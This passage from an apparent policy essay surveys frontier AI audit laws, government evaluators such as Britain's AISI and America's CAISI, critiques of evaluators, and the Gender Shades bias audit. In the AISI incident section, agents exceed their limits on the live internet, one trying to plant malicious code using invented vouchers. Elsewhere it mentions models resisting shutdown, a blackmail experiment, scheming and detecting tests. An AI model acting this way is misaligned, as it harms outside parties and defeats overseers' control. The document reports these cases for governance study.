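Illinois has the strongest law so far. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The state House had passed the bill 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). AI companies also supported it (Governing, *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits*, 2026).

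From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor may see whatever the audit reasonably requires, including unredacted versions of documents the company must publish, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that auditors need demonstrated expertise in frontier model safety and must have no financial conflicts. Their reports assess the company's internal controls and whether it substantially complied with the law. The attorney general can seek penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors judge a company largely against a framework the company wrote itself,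 so a developer that promises little will find it easier to pass.

SB 813, one of two laws California enacted on September 9, gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to publish criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the law as voluntary and flexible. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the final text, IVOs may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result.

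From January 1, 2029, AB 1405 will require auditors to join a public register before they sell or carry out audits of the controls a company needs to comply with California law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). They must tell the company what they could not examine, keep their evidence for ten years, and never audit systems they helped to build. An earlier version barred them from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law forbids individual auditors only from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor could still sign a favourable report in the hope of a job offer soon afterwards.

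Signing the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. They can skip the outside test if the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they look early for a qualified evaluator and can't find one, for example after a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The second exception could matter a great deal while there are so few evaluators.

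The FRONTIER Act would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need the annual compliance audit. Only developers with revenue above $5 billion and spending above $10 billion would need IVO assessments. The bill was still in committee on September 9, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

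The White House Accord of September 29 is the weakest of these instruments because no court can enforce it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and the Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

| Measure and status in December 2026 | Who must submit to an audit | Who does it | Who sees the result | What follows a bad result |
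|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315: law, audits from 2028 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | An independent auditor the developer hires | The developer, with a summary for the public | Possible penalties if the developer broke the law |
| California SB 813: law, criteria due by 2028 | Nobody | A state-designated IVO, if a developer wants one | No duty to publish individual audits | The audit may count as evidence in a lawsuit |
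| California AB 1405: law, register due by 2029 | Nobody new | Registered auditors | The audited company | No new penalty for the company |
| EU Code of Practice: voluntary, in use | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, with exceptions | Qualified independent evaluators | The EU's AI Office | The European Commission can demand changes or impose fines under the AI Act |
| FRONTIER Act: a bill, last recorded in a House committee | Large developers, with extra checks on the largest | An auditor for compliance and a licensed IVO for adequacy | The Commerce Department and state attorneys general who opt in, with a public summary of the compliance audit | The IVO prescribes corrections |
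| White House Accord: voluntary pledge | Nobody by law, though six companies made the pledge | An outside auditor or evaluator | No legal duty to publish | Nothing enforceable |

PolicyRisk's *HR9925* says the federal bill would give developers 30 days to publish the summary and a redacted report. Virginia has only ordered a study of whether IVOs would work, according to DLA Piper (2026).

The Illinois duty doesn't start until 2028, so no developer has yet gone through a safety audit required by an American frontier AI law. The best evidence so far on mandatory AI audits comes from a city law about hiring software.

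### New York City's warning

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An independent auditor must check the tool for bias every year, and the employer must post a summary on its website and tell candidates about the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit results and the notice to candidates. Only 18 employers, about 5%, had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the notice.

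Wright and colleagues could not say how many of the others had broken the law. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no audit on its website uses no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it.

The posted audits also looked suspiciously good. They report an "impact ratio", which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Employment lawyers often treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign, and nearly all the posted audits reported higher ratios. Perhaps the tools were fair, but employers with bad results may also have found reasons not to publish. The law doesn't require an employer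 to stop using a tool that does badly in its audit.

Enforcement was weak as well. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city agency in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

Illinois has avoided the worst of these problems. A company can't easily dispute whether its revenue exceeds $500 million, and a regulator can keep track of a handful of large developers more easily than thousands of employers. But Illinois hasn't fully solved the problem of consequences. The official summary of SB 315 lists civil penalties for violations but no power to stop a release because of a bad audit.

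### Are the tests and the auditors ready?

Critics say that legislators are requiring audits before anyone knows how to do them well. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law includes third-party audits, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the blueprint's most important requirements depend on methods that "do not yet exist". According to Citizen Portal, a California Chamber of Commerce witness told legislators that an earlier version of AB 1405 was premature because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors, and that a register without such standards would "breed distrust".

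The objection is strong for audits of whether a model is safe, but much weaker for audits of whether a company did what it said it would. METR couldn't settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol within a factor of 20, and no statute would have helped. But an auditor doesn't need a mature science of AI risk to find out whether a company ran the tests in its framework, whether managers saw the results before a release, or whether a monitor was switched on. The Illinois approach is therefore less ambitious than the FRONTIER Act's IVOs but easier to carry out now. The dates in the laws also leave some time to develop standards, and California's agency must review its IVO criteria regularly.

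There may not be enough qualified auditors. METR is small and already works inside two of the largest developers, and an AAL-2 audit takes months. Independence rules shrink the pool further, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists in fields such as biology or security, much as a building contractor does. Licensed accountants are another possible source, since AB 1405 lets them meet many of its requirements by following their own professional standards. They know how to check records and controls but would need help to judge a test for scheming. Brundage worries that suddenly requiring audits by law could lead firms to produce huge numbers of poor ones to meet unrealistic deadlines.

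Cost is a less serious problem for the companies these laws cover. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. For a company that only just meets the Illinois threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Continuous audits at AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. Governments also have to pay. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) cites an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year to run the register proposed in an earlier version of the bill.

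There is a reasonable argument for the Frontier Model Forum's more limited position, which supports outside assessment "in appropriate contexts". A developer knows its systems best, and a fixed annual audit could take scarce experts away from a more urgent problem, such as a new model with unfamiliar abilities. But without a legal duty, the developer decides which contexts are appropriate, and it will probably be least willing to invite outsiders when it expects an embarrassing result. AI companies backed the Illinois bill, so some developers evidently accept more than the Forum's position requires. They may prefer a rule that also binds their competitors, or they may not expect an audit against their own framework to do them much harm.

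### What a pass would prove

A legally required audit could also make people trust a company more than the evidence justifies. An AAL-1 auditor might spend a few weeks with one model and find no problem, and the developer could then advertise itself as independently audited. Few customers would ask about the assurance level. Assurance levels would help only if laws required auditors to state them prominently, and neither California law mentions them. AB 1405 requires auditors to describe gaps in their evidence, but only in the report they give to the company. California must also publish a notice that registering an auditor doesn't mean the state endorses it, but most people won't see the notice.

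A developer that can choose its auditor can also look for a lenient one. If three firms bid for a job, the company could, without breaking any rule, hire the one that asks for the least access. Illinois forbids financial conflicts of interest but still has the developer hire the auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms, public disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

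They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal to oversee company auditors. The new body could inspect an auditor's work and take away its accreditation. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department a similar power over IVOs, and California's agency will be able to remove auditors from its register. Lawsuits could also discipline auditors, but a June draft of the federal bill would have shielded IVOs from liability, according to IAPP's *A View From DC*.

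The threat of losing its licence will influence an IVO only if the licensing agency can recognise a bad audit. The agency's staff would need to understand frontier models well enough to see that an IVO had used an easy test or missed a dangerous system. Private companies are already competing for the few people who can do that.

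## Fourth view: put evaluators in government

An agency can recognise a bad audit only if it has people with the skills to audit models well. Supporters of the fourth view want those people to test models themselves, as government employees. They argue that a state institute can brief ministers directly, use secret intelligence, draw on public money, and ask developers for access with government backing.

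Britain has gone furthest in putting evaluators in government. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), which opened in November 2023, describes itself as a directorate of the science department. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and recruiting top technical staff for less than private companies pay.

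### What a government adds

AISI is unusually close to power. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In September 2025 AISI appointed an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. When AISI's directors sent the prime minister de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), his office published it the next day. METR, which is outside government, would first have to persuade someone in Downing Street to read its report.

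Government staff can also build tests from classified information, such as what intelligence agencies know about weapons programmes. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that some private employees hold security clearances, but companies can't work with the most sensitive material. They also warn against exaggerating this advantage, since much of the work on biological risk needs no clearance.

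Public money is a smaller advantage than it used to be. Christina Knight, a former adviser at the American institute, argues in Frazier, Knight and Patja's *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (2025) that many independent researchers lack the computing power for thorough safety research and governments can pay for it. Comparisons in the American press put AISI's annual budget at roughly $80 million to $90 million. But METR's donors promised around $71 million in six months of 2026, so at least one private evaluator can now raise money on a similar scale.

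AISI can't legally compel a developer to share a model, so its access is less secure than its government status suggests. Of the ten institutes and similar bodies that Knight counted in 2025, only the European Union's AI Office was a regulator. Developers still have good reasons to cooperate with a government that could regulate them later and may buy their products. They let AISI test models before release and without the filters that block hacking requests, though METR also got a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual filters.

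A government also has the authority to decide how much danger is acceptable. AISI has worked on capability thresholds, which are abilities that should trigger a response once a test finds them. It wants to define in advance which results would cross each threshold. A private evaluator can propose thresholds, but an elected government has a better claim to set them for everyone.

### How AISI's findings travel: Claude Mythos Preview

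Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and suggested that the model was too dangerous to release publicly. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, reports that governments disagreed about the threat but wanted independent verification. AISI had early access to Mythos and had tested models' hacking skills since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models.

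The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is the institute's usual "capture the flag" test, in which a model searches a target computer for hidden text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

These challenges test one skill at a time, while a real attack on a company may need dozens of connected steps. AISI had therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so AISI expected that it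 would have done better with a higher limit.

The simulated network had no defenders, and Mythos faced no penalty for setting off security alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access to the network. It couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos failed a second simulation, of industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

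AISI's findings reach developers, the government and the public in different ways. AISI reports to developers privately, and some of those findings later appear in system cards. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI discovered. Inside government, AISI contributes to regulatory work and shares its findings with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on cyber defence. Outsiders rarely see these exchanges, so it is hard to tell how often they change a decision. For the public, AISI publishes posts. Its post on Mythos ended with advice for organisations to install security updates, control access and keep proper logs, and referred them to an NCSC scheme for help. METR's post on Sol had no comparable advice for a hospital or a small business.

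People drew different but fair conclusions from AISI's post on Mythos, even though it came from a government body. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, said that AISI's analysis supported Anthropic's claims. Tom Quinn, writing for the technology site DIGIT, said the question was still open because AISI couldn't show that Mythos threatened well-defended systems.

AISI has also had to revise its estimates quickly. In November 2025 it put the doubling time for AI's hacking abilities at eight months, and by February it had lowered that figure to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, and that a newer version of Mythos completed all of AISI's attack simulations.

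### An accident in AISI's own tests

On July 28, 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a hacking test. They found that AI agents had been acting against real people and organisations on the live internet. They stopped the tests within about an hour, and AISI published an account roughly a week later.

The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it, but the project's human maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

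AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of a sealed environment. It had also switched off the developers' hacking filters to see what the models could do at their best. AISI admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider the risk of open internet access as models improved, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test live. In some runs, faulty instructions had led the agent to conclude that it could solve the task only by going beyond its limits. AISI promised tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved as intended, and said it intended to have METR review the incident.

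The report also presented the accident as a discovery, "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". That is partly fair, since the behaviour was new and AISI did find it. But people would probably be sceptical if a developer made the same argument about its own accident.

Reactions differed over who was responsible. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, treated the incident as another case of AI systems misbehaving during tests. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reported AISI's request for "caution and nuance". Willison wrote more bluntly that "It happened again", and that this time AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies".

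AISI evidently kept its standing with ministers, since in October the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The disclosure may not be the reason for the funding, because the article linked the package to incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and to wider fears about hacking. Opinion in the press was more mixed. The day before the announcement, Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether AISI was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. By November Cavanaugh and Camilleri were calling it "highly effective", but they warned that its reliance on developers' goodwill threatened its way of working. Nobody seems to have measured whether the public trusts AISI more or less since August.

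### New ministers, new names

A state institute works for whoever is in power. AISI began as the AI Safety Institute, and its priorities in 2024 included AI's effects on individuals and society. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute, which did not require a new law. They said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and not focus on bias or freedom of speech. AISI has since published a large study of how AI models persuade people, so the change was narrower in practice than it sounded.

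The American institute has changed more. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses it. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president's preferred term for AI.

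Knight said in 2025 that she had seen no shift in what the world's institutes worked on, but that was before the American institute was first renamed. The centre's priorities now include promotion as well as testing. In March, NIST (2026) listed five, including the spread of AI through the American economy, the adoption of American AI abroad, and competition with China. NIST says the centre's current duties also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The centre therefore has a conflict of interest even though no developer pays it, and a French or Kenyan official might reasonably wonder how it would handle a serious flaw in an American model.

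### What the American centre does now

CAISI still tests models, but its direct access to officials gives it little influence when they listen to others. Transformer reported in July that CAISI had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but that nobody in the federal government or the AI companies was legally obliged to listen to it. When the administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, CAISI had apparently run its own tests days earlier, and its head had reportedly received a technical briefing. The decision seems to have depended far more on a struggle among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

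The centre's leadership has been unstable. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, found that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House would alter or mute the centre's findings, while others thought the arrangement might bring it more attention and money. Congress allocates the centre $10 million a year, and a government technology loan raised its total for 2026 to about $15 million.

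In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, Transformer reported, and by August members of Congress were asking why. The centre still publishes some work. NIST's list of its output includes an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, and advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing, issued under the centre's newest name. The Associated Press was therefore too broad in writing that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". NIST says the centre also evaluated another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in the spring. The halt may apply mainly to American models, where a critical report would be most awkward for the administration, but NIST's list isn't enough to confirm that.

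The centre can also influence companies less publicly, through government purchasing. *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (Smith, 2026) describes an agreement under which the centre helps federal agencies assess AI tools before and after they start using them. A developer that ignores a report may still care about losing a government customer.

A bipartisan Senate bill from February would write the centre into law, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*, and a House committee approved a similar bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The House bill would authorise $20 million. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but it wouldn't by itself stop a White House from choosing a compliant director or holding back a report.

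### A report for many governments

The International AI Safety Report gives evaluators a second official channel, one that no single government controls. It grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 30 countries have nominated experts to its advisory panel. The report reviews existing research and makes no policy recommendations.

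They run no tests themselves, so they depend on measurements from private evaluators, universities, developers and state institutes. The 2026 edition uses METR's time horizons to describe how quickly AI agents are improving at software tasks. METR's work therefore reaches officials in countries where METR has no contacts. It reaches them through a panel that their own governments helped to choose, which gives the findings a legitimacy that METR would struggle to earn alone.

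The report has had some effect on testing, since AISI used the 2024 interim edition to help decide which risks to treat as critical. But AISI also provides the report's secretariat, so its use of the report is weak evidence of influence on other governments. An annual review is also slow for a field where the main measurements can double within months, though shorter updates have come out between editions.

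### Dividing the work

Thurnherr and colleagues, who include staff of AISI, Apollo and SecureBio, suggest deciding separately for each test who should build it. They would first identify who has the necessary skills, clearance, money and access to models, then choose from that group whoever can work quickly and has few enough conflicts of interest.

A test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon may require classified information and deep access to the model, so they would have a public body build it in-house. Testing whether a model helps people misuse biology that is already public takes biologists but no secrets. For that, they would have governments fund several outside groups, and perhaps require developers to build tests that others can verify. They recommend the same for hacking tests that need only a model's inputs and outputs. AISI has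 instead kept much of its hacking work in-house, which has the advantage that its testers work closely with the NCSC.

They also suggest that institutes negotiate access on behalf of private evaluators, who would then depend less on contracts with developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. Either plan would let a small evaluator criticise a developer with less fear of losing future work.

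Thurnherr and colleagues warned that a state institute could become a "single point of failure" if its budget fell. Events in Washington in 2026 suggest that political control can cause the same problem even when funding continues. Private evaluators can publish results that embarrass a minister, keep working after an election, and check the state's testing, as AISI asked METR to do. They can't read secret intelligence or decide what risk a country should accept. But in the summer of 2026, anyone could read METR's or SecureBio's independent assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, regardless of what the White House allowed government testers to publish.

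## Fifth view: findings need public pressure behind them

Nobody had to act on METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol once it was public. People who hold the fifth view think most safety findings end this way. They argue that a company changes course when it would lose customers, staff or political goodwill by ignoring a finding, and that only a public that knows and cares can cause those losses. Some also say that evaluators make public pressure less likely.

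### The case against evaluators

Gabriel Alfour makes that case in his essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*. He advises ControlAI, a group that campaigns about the risk of human extinction from superintelligence. Alfour (2026) writes in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that most voters and policymakers have never heard of the danger. He thinks AI policy groups worry too much about looking respectable when they could tell people about it.

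His first premise is that an evaluation matters only if someone has to act on it. The first two assumptions Apollo Research had published about its own work were that regulations would require independent audits and would require action after a worrying result. Alfour answered that no such regulation existed. As far as he knew, no outside evaluation had ever forced a company to block, delay or restrict a model.

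He is too sweeping about the law, since the EU's Code of Practice and the Illinois statute both provide for outside checks. He is closer to the truth about consequences, because an unfavorable audit in Illinois won't stop a release.

Several people who replied to the essay argued the reverse of this premise, saying that somebody has to develop the tests first because legislators can't easily require a test that nobody knows how to run. METR described its early work in similar terms, saying that its top priority was the science of evaluation and that it wanted to build methods a government, a developer's own team or another auditor could use. This is a reasonable defence, but it doesn't settle how long evaluators should prepare for a law before anyone campaigns for one.

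Alfour's second premise is that the burden of proof should fall on AI companies. Because leading AI researchers have warned of human extinction and disagree widely about how likely it is, he thinks a company should have to show that its research won't kill everyone before it continues. Under outside evaluation, the company carries on unless somebody finds a specific danger. The separate essay *Shifting the burden of proof* makes the same criticism of testers who treat a model as safe when they find nothing. Finding nothing is weak evidence when a tester had four days, or when the model could detect that it was being tested.

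Evaluators' reviews of risk reports are a partial answer, since the developer has to make the case for safety. That puts the burden of proof roughly where Alfour wants it, but a developer that fails to meet it faces no penalty. When METR found fault with Anthropic's February report, no rule required Anthropic to stop anything.

One reply to Alfour pointed out that the burden of proof nearly always starts with the public, because an activity is legal until legislators restrict it. It gave drug regulation as an example. The United States greatly strengthened its demands for proof from drug makers in 1962, after earlier rules had laid the groundwork and a disaster had caused a public outcry. That history supports both sides, since the groundwork helped but wasn't enough on its own.

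The third premise is that evaluators give companies respectability they haven't earned. Companies decide which evaluators get early access, when, and under what secrecy terms, and some evaluators proudly list the companies as partners. Senior evaluators have often worked at the companies they now test. An official who hears that outsiders have examined a model may relax, especially if the outsiders never call the situation urgent. Alfour reported that Google searches for "extinction" on evaluators' websites found two results for METR, one for Apollo and none for AISI. He also wrote that insiders had told him they couldn't criticise companies publicly without losing access, but the insiders are anonymous, so nobody can check the claim.

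The word search is a crude measure, because METR's mission statement includes the phrase "catastrophic risks". METR has also tried to decline the respectability, for example by objecting to the word "audited", though officials may not remember that objection. Other defenders noted that financial regulators also hire from the firms they oversee, because expertise is scarce. They said critics should judge evaluators by their conduct. METR does fairly well by that standard, since it criticised Anthropic and kept its access.

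Alfour adds that evaluators use charitable and public money to test companies' products for free. Evaluators can't easily avoid this criticism, because taking the companies' money would invite a worse one, that they aren't independent.

His last premise is that evaluation attracts staff and donors who fear extinction but would rather not say so publicly, and that it draws effort away from winning a ban on superintelligence. He suggests that these people support ControlAI instead, so he has a stake in the answer. This premise is the weakest part of his case, because nobody seems to have counted how many evaluators would otherwise have become campaigners. A biologist who tests models at SecureBio might just as easily have stayed in a laboratory or joined a developer.

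ControlAI still relies on technical findings. Alfour writes that it now tends to cite a report by the research group Palisade about models resisting shutdown, and Anthropic's blackmail experiment, rather than work by evaluators such as METR. Representative Dunn also brought up the blackmail experiment in the House. Campaigners and politicians evidently want evidence that voters can picture.

### Can a result do the advocacy?

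Holly Elmore founded the American branch of the protest group PauseAI, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. In a discussion of a new AI benchmark, she recalled that people once expected alarming test results to shock lawmakers into action. She thinks this can't happen, because most people know too little about frontier AI and the law has too few precedents for its risks. "There is no scientific result that will do the advocacy work for us," she wrote. She thinks findings need to come with recommendations, policies and enforcement.

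Another participant, Jim Babcock, replied that experts also use evaluations to understand how far AI has come, so they aren't only for advocacy. Forecasters constantly use METR's time horizons this way. But others objected that nobody had agreed what should happen when a model reached a given score, so knowing the score didn't lead to action.

METR has supplied some of the recommendations Elmore asks for, but it can't enforce them. In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), METR's founder said that its policy work included recommending which safeguards should follow from which results. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argues in *A starter guide for Evals* that evaluations improve the decisions of the public and lawmakers but aren't sufficient. David Manheim's *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* defends evaluations more modestly, arguing that even a bad one gives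 some information if the people who receive it understand what it measured.

Events in 2026 support half of Elmore's claim. Officials turned their attention to evaluators because of the Hugging Face attack and an argument among executives, not because of a test score or a mass campaign. This is stronger evidence that findings alone don't get officials' attention than that findings need a protest movement.

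One reader of Alfour's essay made a more uncomfortable argument for pressure. An official who hears that a model can't yet cause a catastrophe may turn to other problems, and later wish that someone had pushed harder, so it might be kinder to share mainly alarming findings. The reader admitted that this wasn't a solid basis for decisions. An evaluator that adopted it would soon have nothing to offer. METR, for example, would have had to withhold its trial showing that AI slowed programmers down.

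Some officials already suspect evaluators of chasing publicity. When a paper found that many tests for scheming relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions, David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, said the tests were "effectively designed to grab headlines" (Transformer, *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*). A campaign built on a weak test would be easy for such critics to attack.

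### Gender Shades

People who want auditors to seek publicity can point to a success in a different branch of AI. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT, found that face-analysis software couldn't detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) then tested three commercial products that classify faces as male or female, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product was called Face++.

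The two existing collections of test photographs that Buolamwini and Gebru examined were poorly suited to the job, because about 80% of the people in one and 86% in the other had lighter skin. They built a new collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, which have many women in parliament and, between them, a wide range of skin colours. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers counted the lower three types as lighter and the upper three as darker.

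They ran the portraits through the products in April and May 2017. Error rates differed greatly between groups, though the overall rates looked tolerable. The last two columns of the table show the gap in error rates between the groups each product handled worst and best, both in that test and in a repeat 15 months later.

| Product | Error, all faces | Error, darker-skinned women | Error, lighter-skinned men | Gap in 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
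|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 0.0% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |

Poor photographs from some African parliaments might have explained the result, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were about as sharp as the European ones. They found the same pattern there, and every mistake Microsoft's product made on the South African portraits involved a darker-skinned woman.

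*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) describes how the researchers released their findings and how the companies responded. Much as security researchers report software flaws, they sent each company the paper on December 19, 2017, with the companies' names removed, which gave everyone time to respond. The New York Times covered the study on February 9, 2018, and the published version named all three companies. A website and a video explained the study to people who don't read conference papers. Raji and Buolamwini think it helped to name several rivals at once, because each had to worry that another would fix its product first.

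IBM released a new version after 66 days, and Microsoft and Megvii each took a little over six months. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. No company had received the portraits, so none could have trained its product on them.

Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first study hadn't named. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that being named made a difference. Nobody had run the test on Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too, and one of the original researchers helped run the follow-up. Still, all three named companies improved most on the group the first study had highlighted, which seems unlikely to be a coincidence.

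Amazon executives complained that the researchers hadn't used the technology as intended. About 45 AI researchers from companies and universities then signed a letter urging Amazon to stop selling the product, Rekognition, to the police, according to Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition*. The signatories replied that products need testing under real conditions, and that one sheriff's office had admitted ignoring Amazon's advice on how confident a match should be (Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*).

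Buolamwini testified about the work to the House science committee in June 2019. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), she reported that media in more than 40 countries had covered her research, and that American coverage ranged from Fox News to the Daily Show. She spoke both as a researcher and as someone the software had failed, and told the committee about an Uber driver who was suing because the app's face check hadn't recognised him. She also described corporate hostility to her research and asked Congress to help keep such work independent.

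### What a catastrophic-risk evaluator could copy

An evaluator can name several companies and compare them on a single test. METR's time-horizon chart does this, but a developer may want to advertise a long time horizon, unlike a 34% error rate. SecureBio's refusal rates are closer to that error rate, because a reporter can explain in one sentence that Sol did worse than the best models, and OpenAI looks bad until it improves.

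Evaluators can easily copy advance notice too, but they have to be more careful about what they publish. A prompt that gets a model to help with a biological weapon can cause harm if published, unlike a photograph of a Finnish politician. SecureBio can release the score but not every question behind it, so readers can check less of the work.

Safety evaluators have a much harder time than bias auditors finding people who have already been harmed. Gender Shades described a failure that was happening in 2018, and a darker-skinned woman could try the software on her own face. An evaluator who warns about a possible pandemic or a rogue deployment is asking people to care about something that may never happen. The Hugging Face attack had a real victim, but it was a technology company.

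Gender Shades also exposed a problem the companies could fix quickly. The named companies' overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so the fix gave them a better product to sell. If an evaluator finds that a model schemes, nobody may know how to fix it, and the only safe response may be an expensive delay. It takes far more public embarrassment to make a company accept that.

Finally, Buolamwini and Gebru didn't need the companies' permission. They used services open to any programmer, so no company could edit the paper or punish them by withdrawing early access. Work inside a company can leave the public with no findings to act on, as happened when AVERI tested Google's Gemini in August 2026. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that the set-up hid AVERI's questions from Google and Google's model weights (the numbers that make up the model)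 from AVERI. Hiding the questions is a clever way to stop a company preparing for the test. But Google received a confidential report and nobody published a safety score, so the public had no result to press Google about.

### Testing without permission

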